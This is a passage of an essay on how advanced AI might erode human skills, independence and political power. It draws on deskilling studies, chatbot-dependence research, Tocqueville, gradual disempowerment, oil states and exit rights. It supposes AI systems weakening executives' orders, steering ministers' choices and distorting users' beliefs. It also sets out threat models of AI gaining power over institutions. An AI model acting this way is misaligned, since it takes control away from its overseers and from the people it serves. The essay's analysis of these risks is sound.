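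Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill in a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
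|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Afterwards, they were no better or worse than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Some did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

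The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the experienced doctors in their trial got no measurable help from AI and had little reason to rely on it, so the trial is a weak test of what happens to experts who do rely on it.

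Training with AI may even help. In a retrospective study of six endoscopists, a very small sample, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that those who had trained with AI got better results in later examinations (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites only the Polish study as evidence of lost unaided skill.

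Even if AI caused the whole fall in Poland, a clinic could have good reason to use it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If detection rises by 8.1 points on days with AI and falls by 6 on days without it, patients do better overall unless the AI is off more than 57% of the time. This calculation is rough because it combines results from different places, but it shows how hospitals could become dependent through a series of sensible decisions.

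Pupils face a different problem, because they may never learn the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Over four maths sessions, some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a guarded tutor, and some with only their usual materials. The guarded tutor had hints from teachers and instructions not to give away answers.

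During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, those who had used the tutor did about as well as pupils who had never had it, while those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI. The guardrails therefore prevented the harm, but the tutor's large advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less.

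A doctor with decades of experience can probably regain a slightly rusty skill in weeks or months, but a pupil who never learned algebra needs years of ordinary lessons and a teacher.

### When nobody understands the whole

A country can lose its understanding of a system even while each specialist remains competent. In the 2000s, the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret material it had last made in the 1980s, to refurbish old nuclear warheads. According to a 2009 Government Accountability Office report, the responsible agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Relearning it took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Engineers eventually found that the original material had depended on an impurity whose importance its makers had never recognised.

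This was one material, made only about twenty years earlier, in a country with many chemists. People would take far longer to recover an understanding of a whole economy that AI had redesigned many times. They might never manage it if the design was beyond them from the start, as the Machines were already beyond Asimov's engineers.

### Needing the system for company

Vashti kisses her instruction book when she is frightened, though it contains little more than instructions on which button to press. People can become attached to chatbots much more easily because chatbots answer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 adults. Participants used ChatGPT every day, by text or through one of two kinds of voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

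Using voice instead of text seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than free conversation, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people.

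The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may simply have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether chatbots make people lonelier overall.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and two academic institutions used an automated system to examine about 1.5 million real-world conversations with Claude for signs that a user was losing control over their own beliefs, values or actions. For example, a user might have the model decide whether their partner was a bad person, or send an intimate message exactly as the model drafted it.

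Severe risk was rare. About 1 in 1,300 conversations could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. About 1 in 1,200 showed severe signs of emotional attachment, and about 1 in 2,500 showed severe signs of reliance on the model. Milder cases were much more common. The riskier conversations became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated them higher than ordinary ones.

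These rates would still mean many people if a chatbot held hundreds of millions of conversations. But the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom see what people did afterwards. A few users came back to say that they regretted sending a message the model had written and should have trusted their own instincts.

There is little evidence about how fast people recover from emotional reliance. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users were so upset that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Most other users presumably adjusted, but someone who has let friendships lapse for a chatbot may need years to rebuild them.

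### People have always depended on things they can't repair

Almost no one in a modern city could purify their own water or repair the electricity grid, yet most city dwellers live longer and better than people who did everything for themselves. Complaints about lost abilities are old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king predicts that writing will make people forgetful and give them the appearance of wisdom without the reality. He was partly right, since few people now memorise long poems, but hardly anyone would give up writing to regain that ability.

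Calculators caused similar fears in schools. Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies and found that pupils' skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. Results were mixed when pupils took tests without them, but calculators did not hold back the development of mathematical skills. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that every new tool weakens its users.

A person who can't repair the grid depends on engineers who can, and those engineers have apprentices, so the skill still exists. City life also relies on many separate organisations, so the people who fix the water pipes can keep working when the telephone network fails. In Forster's story, one system repairs everything and no human engineers could take over from it. AI would create that situation only if it took over the specialists' work as well as everyone else's.

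A calculator leaves most of the thinking to its user. Someone working out how much paint to buy still has to decide which walls to measure, and will notice that an answer of 4,000 litres is far too high. A chatbot can take over the whole problem, including judging whether the answer makes sense.

### When the lost skill is judgement

In an interview in Engelsberg Ideas' *The real risk of AI* (2026), the journalist Sarah O'Connor describes a translator named Petr who writes Czech subtitles for English television. English has one word for "you", but Czech has a formal and an informal one, so Petr has to decide how well two characters know each other and when to switch. A second calculator can confirm a sum, but only another person or system with good judgement can assess whether Petr switched at the right moment. People develop this kind of judgement by making many small decisions, which AI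 now makes for them.

Judgement may also fade faster than more physical skills. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots who normally flew with a lot of automation fly by hand in a simulator. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft, even if they had rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

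Checking the system includes recognising such failures, and AI could weaken this skill while making people need it more. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and in a quiz afterwards they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which becomes a larger part of engineers' work as they hand over more of their coding.

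Existing expertise only partly protects people from following an AI's bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Training people about AI does not fully solve the problem either. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors with such training still followed a model's bad advice.

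People also fail to use good advice. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. So checking a model's advice well has to include accepting it when it is right, not just being more suspicious.

A nurse can spot one absurd alarm, but somebody has to collect thousands of cases to find out that a warning system is generally poor. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, it ranked the first as the higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

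Losing the ability to check a system's work can also outweigh improvements in the system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a diagnostic system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases and a skilled doctor catches 8, leaving 2 that affect patients. Later, the system makes 5 mistakes, but doctors who have had little practice catch 1. Now 4 mistakes affect patients, twice as many as before. If doctors working alone would make 50 mistakes, patients are still far safer with the system than without it, and nobody is likely to notice that their safety has declined.

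### Russell's argument about enfeeblement

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks people could lose their abilities even under a perfectly aligned AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that civilisation has survived only because each generation taught the next. Books can store knowledge, but until now people have had to understand it to use it. He estimates that, over history, about 100 billion people have spent roughly a trillion person-years learning it and passing it on.

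Machines that can both store knowledge and apply it remove the practical reason for people to learn it. Few people would spend ten years learning surgery if a machine operated better. Each person who decides against it could be making a reasonable choice, but if a whole generation does the same, the next one has no human surgeons to learn from. Russell calls this loss of ability and independence enfeeblement, and thinks it could be very hard to reverse.

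Better engineering might not prevent dependence. An AI that acted in people's long-term interests might sometimes refuse to help, much as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. But adults would probably complain, and could switch to a system that would help if one existed. If none did, the refusal would be a form of paternalism. Russell therefore thinks people would have to change their culture to value ability and independence for their own sake.

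Russell's argument is weakest for skills that people enjoy. Chess is still popular decades after computers became unbeatable at it, and AI tutors could make learning for pleasure easier. Far fewer people are likely to learn sewage treatment for pleasure, so the argument is stronger for skills of that kind.

A society could pay people to keep such skills alive, much as it pays reserve soldiers. If one person in a thousand trained to run water, power and hospitals without AI, a country of 60 million would have 60,000 of them (the figures are invented). They would need regular practice on real equipment, and service would be somewhat worse on those days. With enough practice, they might keep these services running if the AI broke down. Checking a superintelligence's plans would be much harder, because even the best human experts might not be able to follow them.

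## Power: who directs the manager

If even experts cannot follow a manager's plans, people have to rely on whoever directs it to act in their interest. Voters can dismiss a government that fails to do so, and workers can strike. In 1840, Alexis de Tocqueville worried that people might keep the vote and still lose control of their lives. More recently, some writers on AI have worried that governments may have little reason to listen to people once machines do the work, fight the wars and generate the tax revenue.

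### Tocqueville's mild despotism

Tocqueville toured the United States in 1831 and 1832 to see how a democracy worked. His argument in *Democracy in America* starts from equality, by which he mainly means the absence of inherited ranks. In an aristocracy, he writes, a single chain connects everyone from the peasant to the king. People always have somebody above them whose protection they need and somebody below them whose help they can claim. Democracy breaks this chain, and people who owe their neighbours nothing and expect nothing from them settle into a small circle of family and friends, leaving society to look after itself. Tocqueville calls this individualism, and he thinks it comes from a calm misjudgement rather than from greed.

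People also come to love equality more than freedom. Equality gives everyone small pleasures every day without effort, while freedom takes work and may not bring benefits for years. Anyone can see the disorder that freedom sometimes causes, but the harm from extreme equality builds up slowly, and people are used to it by the time it is serious.

Isolated people spend their energy on private comforts and struggle to act together, so the central government takes over one task after another. Tocqueville describes the result in a chapter on the despotism democratic nations have to fear. A tutelary power, a mild authority that treats citizens as permanent children, looks after their safety, pleasures, work and inheritances, until all that remains is to "spare them all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". It seldom forces anyone to act, but its many small rules constantly hold people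 back. A Roman emperor could kill almost anyone, but he lacked the information and staff to run everybody's daily life, so most people hardly felt his power.

Elections continue in the society Tocqueville describes. He thinks people want both to be led and to be free, and try to have both by electing their guardian. They are then independent only while they vote. He objects that freedom matters more in small things than in great ones. Someone who has to obey officials every day over trifles gradually stops using their own will, though no single rule seems worth resisting. And people who have lost the habit of running their own affairs will choose their rulers badly. He expects that such a state would not last, and that its citizens would either create freer institutions or submit to a single ruler.

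Tocqueville wrote that a despot wants people kept apart, and does not mind being unloved as long as his subjects feel no love for each other either. In his view, the Americans had found a remedy for this isolation in local government. A man may not see how national policy affects him, but he understands at once if someone proposes a road across the end of his land. He goes to the meeting, finds that he needs his neighbours' support, and has to do something for them in return.

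Later history supports Tocqueville only in part. The Nordic governments regulate and provide far more than any government did in 1840, yet their citizens vote in large numbers and join unions and clubs. So people can live with a very active state for generations without losing the habit of self-rule. But these countries leave much of their administration to municipalities, which is close to what Tocqueville recommended.

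Halikias (2025) explains in *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination* why people who hate being ruled might accept a tutelary power. They look for visible superiors and get rid of them, but submit to public opinion, the market and the administration because these are impersonal. An AI system might be even easier to accept, since nobody has to show it deference. Halikias confines the argument to free white men. In 1840, the United States held more than two million people in slavery, and power over them was neither mild nor impersonal.

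### From officials to AI

Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine*, a 2026 lecture, applies two of Tocqueville's fears to AI assistants. He feared the tutelary state, which controls what people do, and the pressure of majority opinion, which controls what they think. An assistant could control both. The lecture imagines Elena, a journalist who first uses AI to summarise long documents and ends up using it for almost everything. She works faster, her editor is delighted, and she feels that she is thinking for herself. But her rivals ask the same assistant, so they all receive the same view of the story, and nobody writes the article that would have challenged it.

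The lecture treats the ownership of AI models as a separate problem from their effect on people's habits. It assigns the first to Montesquieu, who wanted to divide power between institutions, and the second to Tocqueville. The two are hard to separate in Elena's case, because if every journalist in a country relies on one assistant, its owner can influence what all of them write.

The same thing can happen inside a government. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how AI systems that find, rank, summarise and draft documents could gain power without seizing it. Suppose a minister receives forty drafts a day, and each takes a minute to approve but a day to check properly. She will approve most of them unchecked. She still has the legal authority, but the system that chose the options has much of the power. Human civil servants have always had some of this power too, but they disagree with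 one another, and some talk to journalists. If the AI system also resolves failures before they become public, voters have less to argue about. The paper suggests a right to inspect what such a system left out.

Tocqueville described a state answerable to voters, and nobody elects an AI company. This is a correct objection to these comparisons, but it makes his argument more worrying when the manager is a company or a superintelligence that nobody can dismiss. Tocqueville thought an elected guardian infinitely preferable to giving all the powers of government to an "irresponsible person or body of persons", meaning rulers who answer to nobody. He called that the worst form democratic despotism could take. Under an elected ruler, he argued, people can at least imagine that they are obeying themselves, and they get something back for the independence they give up.

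Tocqueville's state still needs its subjects to work, vote, administer and fight, which limits how helpless it can make them, as an anonymous prize-winning essay in Cosmos Institute's *Tocqueville and Technology* points out. If AI takes over these tasks, people may become superfluous as well as childlike. Voluntary groups such as chess clubs offer some hope, according to the essay, because they will always need members.

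### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they have needed people to function. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to influence what happens to them and their society. This could happen even if no AI rebels or seeks power, if organisations keep replacing people with AI that is cheaper and better.

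People matter to the economy as workers and customers. Companies pay wages because they need the work, and they decide what to produce based on what people buy with those wages. If AI does the work for less, companies that keep their human staff will tend to lose out to those that replace them. People without wages or other income can't buy much, so companies have less reason to make things for them. Production could shift towards the chips, land and electricity that machines and their owners still need.

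Culture depends on people as authors and audiences. Songs, beliefs and customs have had to appeal to people to spread, and those that badly harmed their followers tended to lose them. AI can already write, compose and keep people company. If it produced most of what people read and heard, and AI systems learned from one another's output, ideas could spread widely without doing people any good. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that this could begin while people are still involved, because teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work expressed their members' values less faithfully.

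A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. It also needs officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to fight for it, and unlike reliably obedient machines, these people can refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers refused to keep shooting at demonstrators and joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days.

These losses can reinforce one another. Companies can spend some of their profits from automation on lobbying and on media that present it as natural. A government with growing revenue from AI has less reason to resist automation, and people who spend their days with AI companions may find it harder to organise. Attempts to repair one loss can also put more strain on something else. For example, if the government replaces people's lost wages with an income, they depend on their votes to protect it, but by then AI may be shaping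 what voters hear and drafting the laws they vote about.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may live very well. Government could become much more efficient, and politicians would still hold office, but they would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. In the absolute form, people could no longer protect themselves or get what they need to live.

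David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". There are many exceptions in history. Slave owners needed slaves, and after plague made labour scarce in the fourteenth century, many lords in eastern Europe eventually tightened their control over their peasants. Being needed protects people mainly if they are free to withhold their work. This weakens Duvenaud's account of the past more than his worry about the future, because people whose work nobody wants would lack that protection even if they were free to stop working.

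### A strike before and after automation

An example with invented figures shows how much people could lose. A government collects €100 billion a month, €80 billion of it from people's work, and has €40 billion in reserve. If everyone goes on strike to demand a free election, the government loses the income from their work and its reserve runs out in about two weeks, so ministers will probably negotiate.

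Thirty years later, machines generate €95 billion of the €100 billion. The same strike now costs the government 5% of its revenue, and the reserve would cover the loss for eight months. If the strikers live on government payments, ministers can also threaten to stop those payments, so the strikers will probably run out of money first.

Companies that own the machines still have leverage over the government. If one company's machines generate €40 billion of the monthly revenue, it can threaten to move them abroad, which would cost the government eight times as much as a strike by the whole population. A government may therefore need to please a handful of executives even if it no longer needs to please its workers.

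The example covers only money. A general strike today also closes hospitals and cuts off electricity, so it would hurt the first government far more than the lost taxes alone. Ministers who expect to lose office at the next election also have to listen to voters regardless of tax revenue, so revenue matters most when a government is considering cancelling the election.

Duvenaud expects citizens who have lost their jobs to become more active in politics, because demanding a larger payment is one of the few ways left to raise their income. If 30% or 40% of people had time to block roads all day, governments might find protest intolerable and restrict it. Governments would also have less reason to hold back, because the economy would no longer depend on workers who can move around freely. Duvenaud adds that people living on a fixed total of government money would compete for it, since whatever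 one group gets, another loses. He concedes that they could also campaign together for a larger total.

### What oil states show

Some governments already get much of their money from something other than their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations. Oil money lets governments keep taxes low and hand out favours, which reduces demands for democracy. It also pays for police and soldiers to suppress opponents. Finally, growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually help democracy develop.

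Comparisons between countries can mislead, because a country with oil may have been undemocratic for some other reason. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using records that go back to 1800. If oil damages democracy, a country should become less democratic, or fail to become more so, as it relies more on oil. Haber and Menaldo found no such pattern.

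Andersen and Ross (2012) re-examined these data in *The Big Oil Change*. They argue that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the profit from oil. In the 1970s many governments gained control of that money, and since about 1980 oil has made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies. This seems a reasonable way to reconcile the two results, though a theory that works only after a certain date deserves some suspicion. Similarly, if private companies keep most of the profits from AI, they will have the independent income that seems to have helped oil-rich dictators, and governments may never get it.

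Latin America does not fit the simple theory. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning showed that oil-rich countries there have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies. Dunning argues that the rich have less to fear from voters if oil can pay for public services. Revenue from AI might have the same effect where wealthy people would otherwise resist democracy to avoid higher taxes.

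In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) explicitly compare AI to oil. They predict that governments and companies that can rely on AI for income will lose their incentive to invest in people. Schools, for instance, currently pay for themselves partly through pupils' future taxes. They expect AI to be worse than oil because it will not run out, will keep improving, and can replace the officials and soldiers that even an oil state needs.

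Drago and Laine's own examples show how differently such governments can behave. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil and gas income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine take these cases from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan fought a serious rebellion in the south during his first years in power.

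The Gulf monarchies come closest to providing a comfortable life for people whose work the economy hardly needs. Most of their citizens pay no income tax, and many have undemanding government jobs, while migrants do most of the work in private companies. Citizens have little say in who governs them. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king promised more than $100 billion in extra wages, housing and benefits, while Bahrain's rulers crushed protests in their country with the help of Saudi troops. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt will protect people for long, because AI could detect plots early and armed drones could defeat an uprising.

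But the Gulf also fits poorly with the view that people do well because others need them. Migrants have few rights although the economy can't do without them, while citizens live well despite being much less necessary to it. Citizenship, family ties and the ruler's fear of revolt seem to matter more there than who does the work.

Norway has both oil wealth and a strong democracy, but it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found the oil. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, and its national fund holds more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, but that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's. On this evidence, countries would do better to strengthen their institutions before AI revenue arrives.

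Drago and Laine probably overstate the importance of economic return. Rich democracies spend more on pensions than on schools, although pensioners will pay much less tax than pupils will. They do so partly because pensioners vote and have children, and because nearly everyone hopes to reach pension age.

### Living like retirees

Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. He thinks everyone could live much as pensioners do now. People would own land, shares and businesses, and live on the income while AI did the work. AI could then have different goals from people and far more power without making people worse off, because both would gain from trade. Barnett compares people to the English aristocracy, whose members lost influence during the industrial revolution but did not necessarily live worse.

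The law would have to protect people from much more powerful beings. Barnett points out that courts and police already protect you from everyone else in your country, who together could easily overpower you and take what you own, so you don't spend your life worrying about it. He also thinks AI systems may deserve moral consideration, so a future in which they flourished could be good even if people had relatively less power.

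Pensioners' savings are secure today partly because judges, police officers and politicians expect to retire too, and many have elderly parents. If AI systems ran the courts, they would have no such reason to respect old people's savings. Losing savings also hurts pensioners more than young workers, because pensioners can't easily earn more. In Barnett's future, everybody would be in the pensioners' position and would depend on property rights more than people do today.

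Duvenaud also compares people to the English aristocracy, but draws the opposite lesson. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet a huge new source of wealth developed mostly without them. He believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

Growth alone could make housing unaffordable, even if nobody stole anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that a household has €1 million, which grows by 2% a year after living costs, while the machine economy grows by 10% a year. After 50 years, the household has about €2.7 million, but the economy is 117 times as large, so the household's share of all wealth has fallen by nearly 98%. It can buy far more manufactured goods than before. But if land prices rise with the economy, a home that cost €300,000 now costs €35 million. Even if the household already owns its home, a 1% property tax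 would take €350,000 a year and use up its savings in about eight years.

A legislature that cared about such households could exempt them from the tax or give them a share of the growth. AI could also help people invest better, which would narrow the gap. So Barnett's future is possible, but it depends on someone with power continuing to protect people's property. Duvenaud expects a long and pleasant period before land or energy becomes scarce, and admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep a small share forever. He still estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what people value will be destroyed by 2100, which seems very confident given that doubt.

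### Whether a few people would be in charge

Other critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* think the owners of AI would keep their power if the AI did what they wanted. A billionaire or a head of government could tell an AI to invest their money, warn them if they were losing control and help them respond. These critics argue that if AI obeys its owners, most people may lose power, but they will lose it to a few other people. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores the related danger that human-level AI could concentrate the world economy enough to break democratic institutions. He considers this danger unlikely but serious.

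Defenders of the paper reply that the people nominally in charge of an institution often can't do what they like with it. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he can't spend it. An AI that serves a ministry or a company might likewise protect the institution's interests against the wishes of its head. Competition also puts pressure on leaders to delegate, because a chief executive who insists on understanding every decision may lose to one who lets AI decide. An executive under that pressure might accept a hundred years of wealth in return for eventually giving up control.

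The critics reply, with good reason, that kings mostly noticed when they were losing power. Charles I was executed in 1649 after a civil war with Parliament, and James II was deposed in 1688. Later monarchs had these examples in mind when they gave way. If the comparison holds, AI would gain power through open conflict, which rulers could see coming, or through the threat of it. But kings also lost power more gradually, because they needed other people's money and administrators, and because some were persuaded by writers who argued against their privileges. AI could become a similarly persuasive adviser.

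Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises these gradual scenarios more broadly for portraying feedback that always makes matters worse and a society that slides towards disaster without much opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people it has excluded, and thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could start it. He also doubts that every country will follow the same path, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions.

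This is a serious gap in a theory that predicts permanent disempowerment everywhere. But Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and the writers succeeded because studios needed scripts. Protest is most likely to work while employers still need the protesters. If people see the danger only after AI has taken over their jobs and the army, they may organise just as well but achieve much less.

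### Telling the outcomes apart

A person with a good home and a reliable income might not know which of these futures they were living in. The differences would appear when people disagreed with the manager or asked for more.

| Outcome | Who can overrule the manager | What happens when most people demand a larger income |
|---|---|---|
| Elected guardian | Voters | The government pays or risks losing office |
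| Protected retirees | Courts, when someone breaks the law | People may get nothing extra, but keep what they own |
| Rule by a few people | The owners or rulers | They get it if the owners or rulers agree |
| Full disempowerment | Nobody | Ministers and owners may agree, but nothing changes |

The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart from outside. One test is what happens when a chief executive or president gives an order that the AI has advised against and that costs the organisation money. If the order takes effect and the organisation survives, a human is still in charge. If AI systems weaken the order, or a rival takes over the business within a year, the human has less power than the title suggests. A company's pledge of human control is not enough evidence, because the company could keep it by having a human approve every recommendation.

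People would also need to know whether the loss was permanent. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost effective influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A parliament that lets AI write its laws could still recover if it kept trained officials, reliable soldiers and the ability to switch the system off, but probably not if it had lost all three, even if it still met regularly.

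Some warning signs would be visible much earlier. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies provided a share close to that 75%, governments would depend on them much more than on workers. Norway shows that we can't predict from such a figure how people will fare. It would therefore also help to watch whether courts still rule against the largest AI companies, and whether the companies obey.

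## Leaving or changing the arrangement

People who dislike how a manager treats them can leave or try to change the arrangement. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers use exit when they switch to another shop and voice when they complain to the owner. Complaints do little for people who have lost their leverage over the manager, so they need exit more.

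Hirschman wanted to explain why competition from lorries had not forced the badly run Nigerian railway to improve. The merchants who cared most about good service could easily switch to lorries (exit), and once they did, they stopped complaining (voice). The government covered the railway's losses, so its managers felt no pressure from lost business or from complaints.

Exit can also strengthen voice, as Hirschman later found in studying East Germany. After Hungary opened its border in 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Crowds in Leipzig began to chant that they were staying, and demanded reforms. The Berlin Wall opened that November.

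### Huxley's islands and the road out of Omelas

The rulers in *Brave New World* suppress dissent, which Hirschman calls "voice", by making dissenters leave, which he calls "exit". Mond sends Alphas who think too independently to islands, where he says they will meet the most interesting people in the world. The writer Helmholtz Watson chooses the Falklands because he thinks bad weather will help him write. His friend Bernard Marx begs to stay in London, and Mond's staff have to sedate him. Mond says that without so many islands the state would have to kill such people. Exile is kinder, but it also keeps anyone who might organise an opposition far from London. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their critics to go into exile for the same reason.

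Nobody in *Brave New World* has a right to move to an island. The Savage asks to go with his friends, and Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment.

The Savage Reservation in New Mexico is the other place outside the system. An electric fence surrounds about sixty thousand people, and anyone born there has to die there. The state has left them alone because the land is too poor to be worth civilising. They would have no protection if somebody found a use for the land. Huxley's last novel, *Island* (1962), ends roughly this way, when a neighbouring dictator invades a small, contented country that has oil.

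Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) is about people who leave although they are well treated. Omelas is a joyful city with no king and no soldiers. Its happiness depends on one child, whom the citizens keep locked in a filthy cellar. They may not clean or comfort the child, or even speak a kind word to it, because the city would then lose everything. Most citizens are between eight and twelve when they see the child. They are furious at first, but over the years they persuade themselves that nothing can be done. A few walk out of the city alone and never return. The narrator can't describe where they go and says the place may not exist.

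The people who walk away from Omelas stop benefiting from the child's misery, but the child stays in the cellar. The city also loses the people most likely to object, as the Nigerian railway did. But Le Guin has made reform impossible without ruining everyone else, so leaving is the only way they can refuse without harming anyone. A real manager may claim, as Mond does, that its arrangement is all or nothing, but people should be slow to believe it.

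### Nozick's framework for utopia

Robert Nozick wanted to base a good society on the freedom to leave. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that no single community could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor. He proposes a framework in which many communities exist side by side, people can join any that will accept them, and nobody may impose an ideal on everyone else.

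Robert Nozick begins with a thought experiment. Suppose you could create any world by imagining it, and everybody in it could do the same and move to the world they imagined. You could not keep a world full of adoring servants, because the servants would leave for a better one. A world would last only if nobody in it could imagine another where they would rather live.

Free movement also affects what each person can ask for. Suppose Ann and nine other potters make 100 pots a day together, and the nine would make 85 without her. If Ann demands 20 pots, the others do better without her. If they offer her 10, another workshop where she would be equally useful can offer her 12 and still gain. Ann will end up with about 15, the amount her work adds.

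In Nozick's real-world version, a community may be as strict as it likes with its members, even banning books or scheduling every hour of their day, provided that adults joined freely and can leave. People could therefore choose a managed life or live elsewhere. A central authority would stop communities from attacking one another or holding members against their will.

Nozick admits that moving costs money and that people may not know what other communities are like. He worries more about children. He says somebody must make sure they learn about the alternatives, but acknowledges that a strict community may not want its young people to hear about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He does not resolve this conflict.

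Advanced AI could also weaken Ann's protection, which comes from the pots she makes. If machines made all the pots, no workshop would need to bid for her. Some communities would surely still welcome newcomers for their company or out of kindness, but they could set the terms. The framework also depends on its central authority staying impartial. Tegmark's benevolent dictator allows similar variety but writes the rules that apply everywhere.

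### What a person needs in order to leave

A legal right to leave is of little use unless people know of an alternative that will take them and have the means to live there. Parents also need to be able to leave without harming their children. These conditions are harder to meet when one system supplies everything.

A manager can keep residents from learning about other ways of life without banning information about them. If residents get nearly all their news and advice from the manager's assistant, the assistant can answer every question honestly and never raise the subject. A reasonable check is whether outsiders can contact residents without the manager's help.

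People often lack the means to leave even small communities that they joined by choice. Members of Israeli kibbutzim shared their income equally, so the most skilled could have earned more elsewhere. The economist Ran Abramitzky argues that joint ownership helped to keep them, because members who left could take little of the property with them. A managed society could give each person a share to take when they leave, but the money would be of little use if the manager owned all the shops. People who left would need land and tools, as well as skills that they may never have learned.

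People who want to leave also need somewhere to go. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country but no right to enter another. People on Earth have no equivalent of the Culture's ships, so they would need a state to admit them or give them land.

Having children makes leaving harder, even if the manager does not punish anyone for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 child in 1,000 dies before age five under the manager's medical care and 10 in 1,000 die outside it. Many parents who would accept the added risk for themselves would stay to protect their children. The manager could offer to treat the children of people who leave, but those families would then still depend on it. Children born outside would also need a way to join, since they did not choose to live there.

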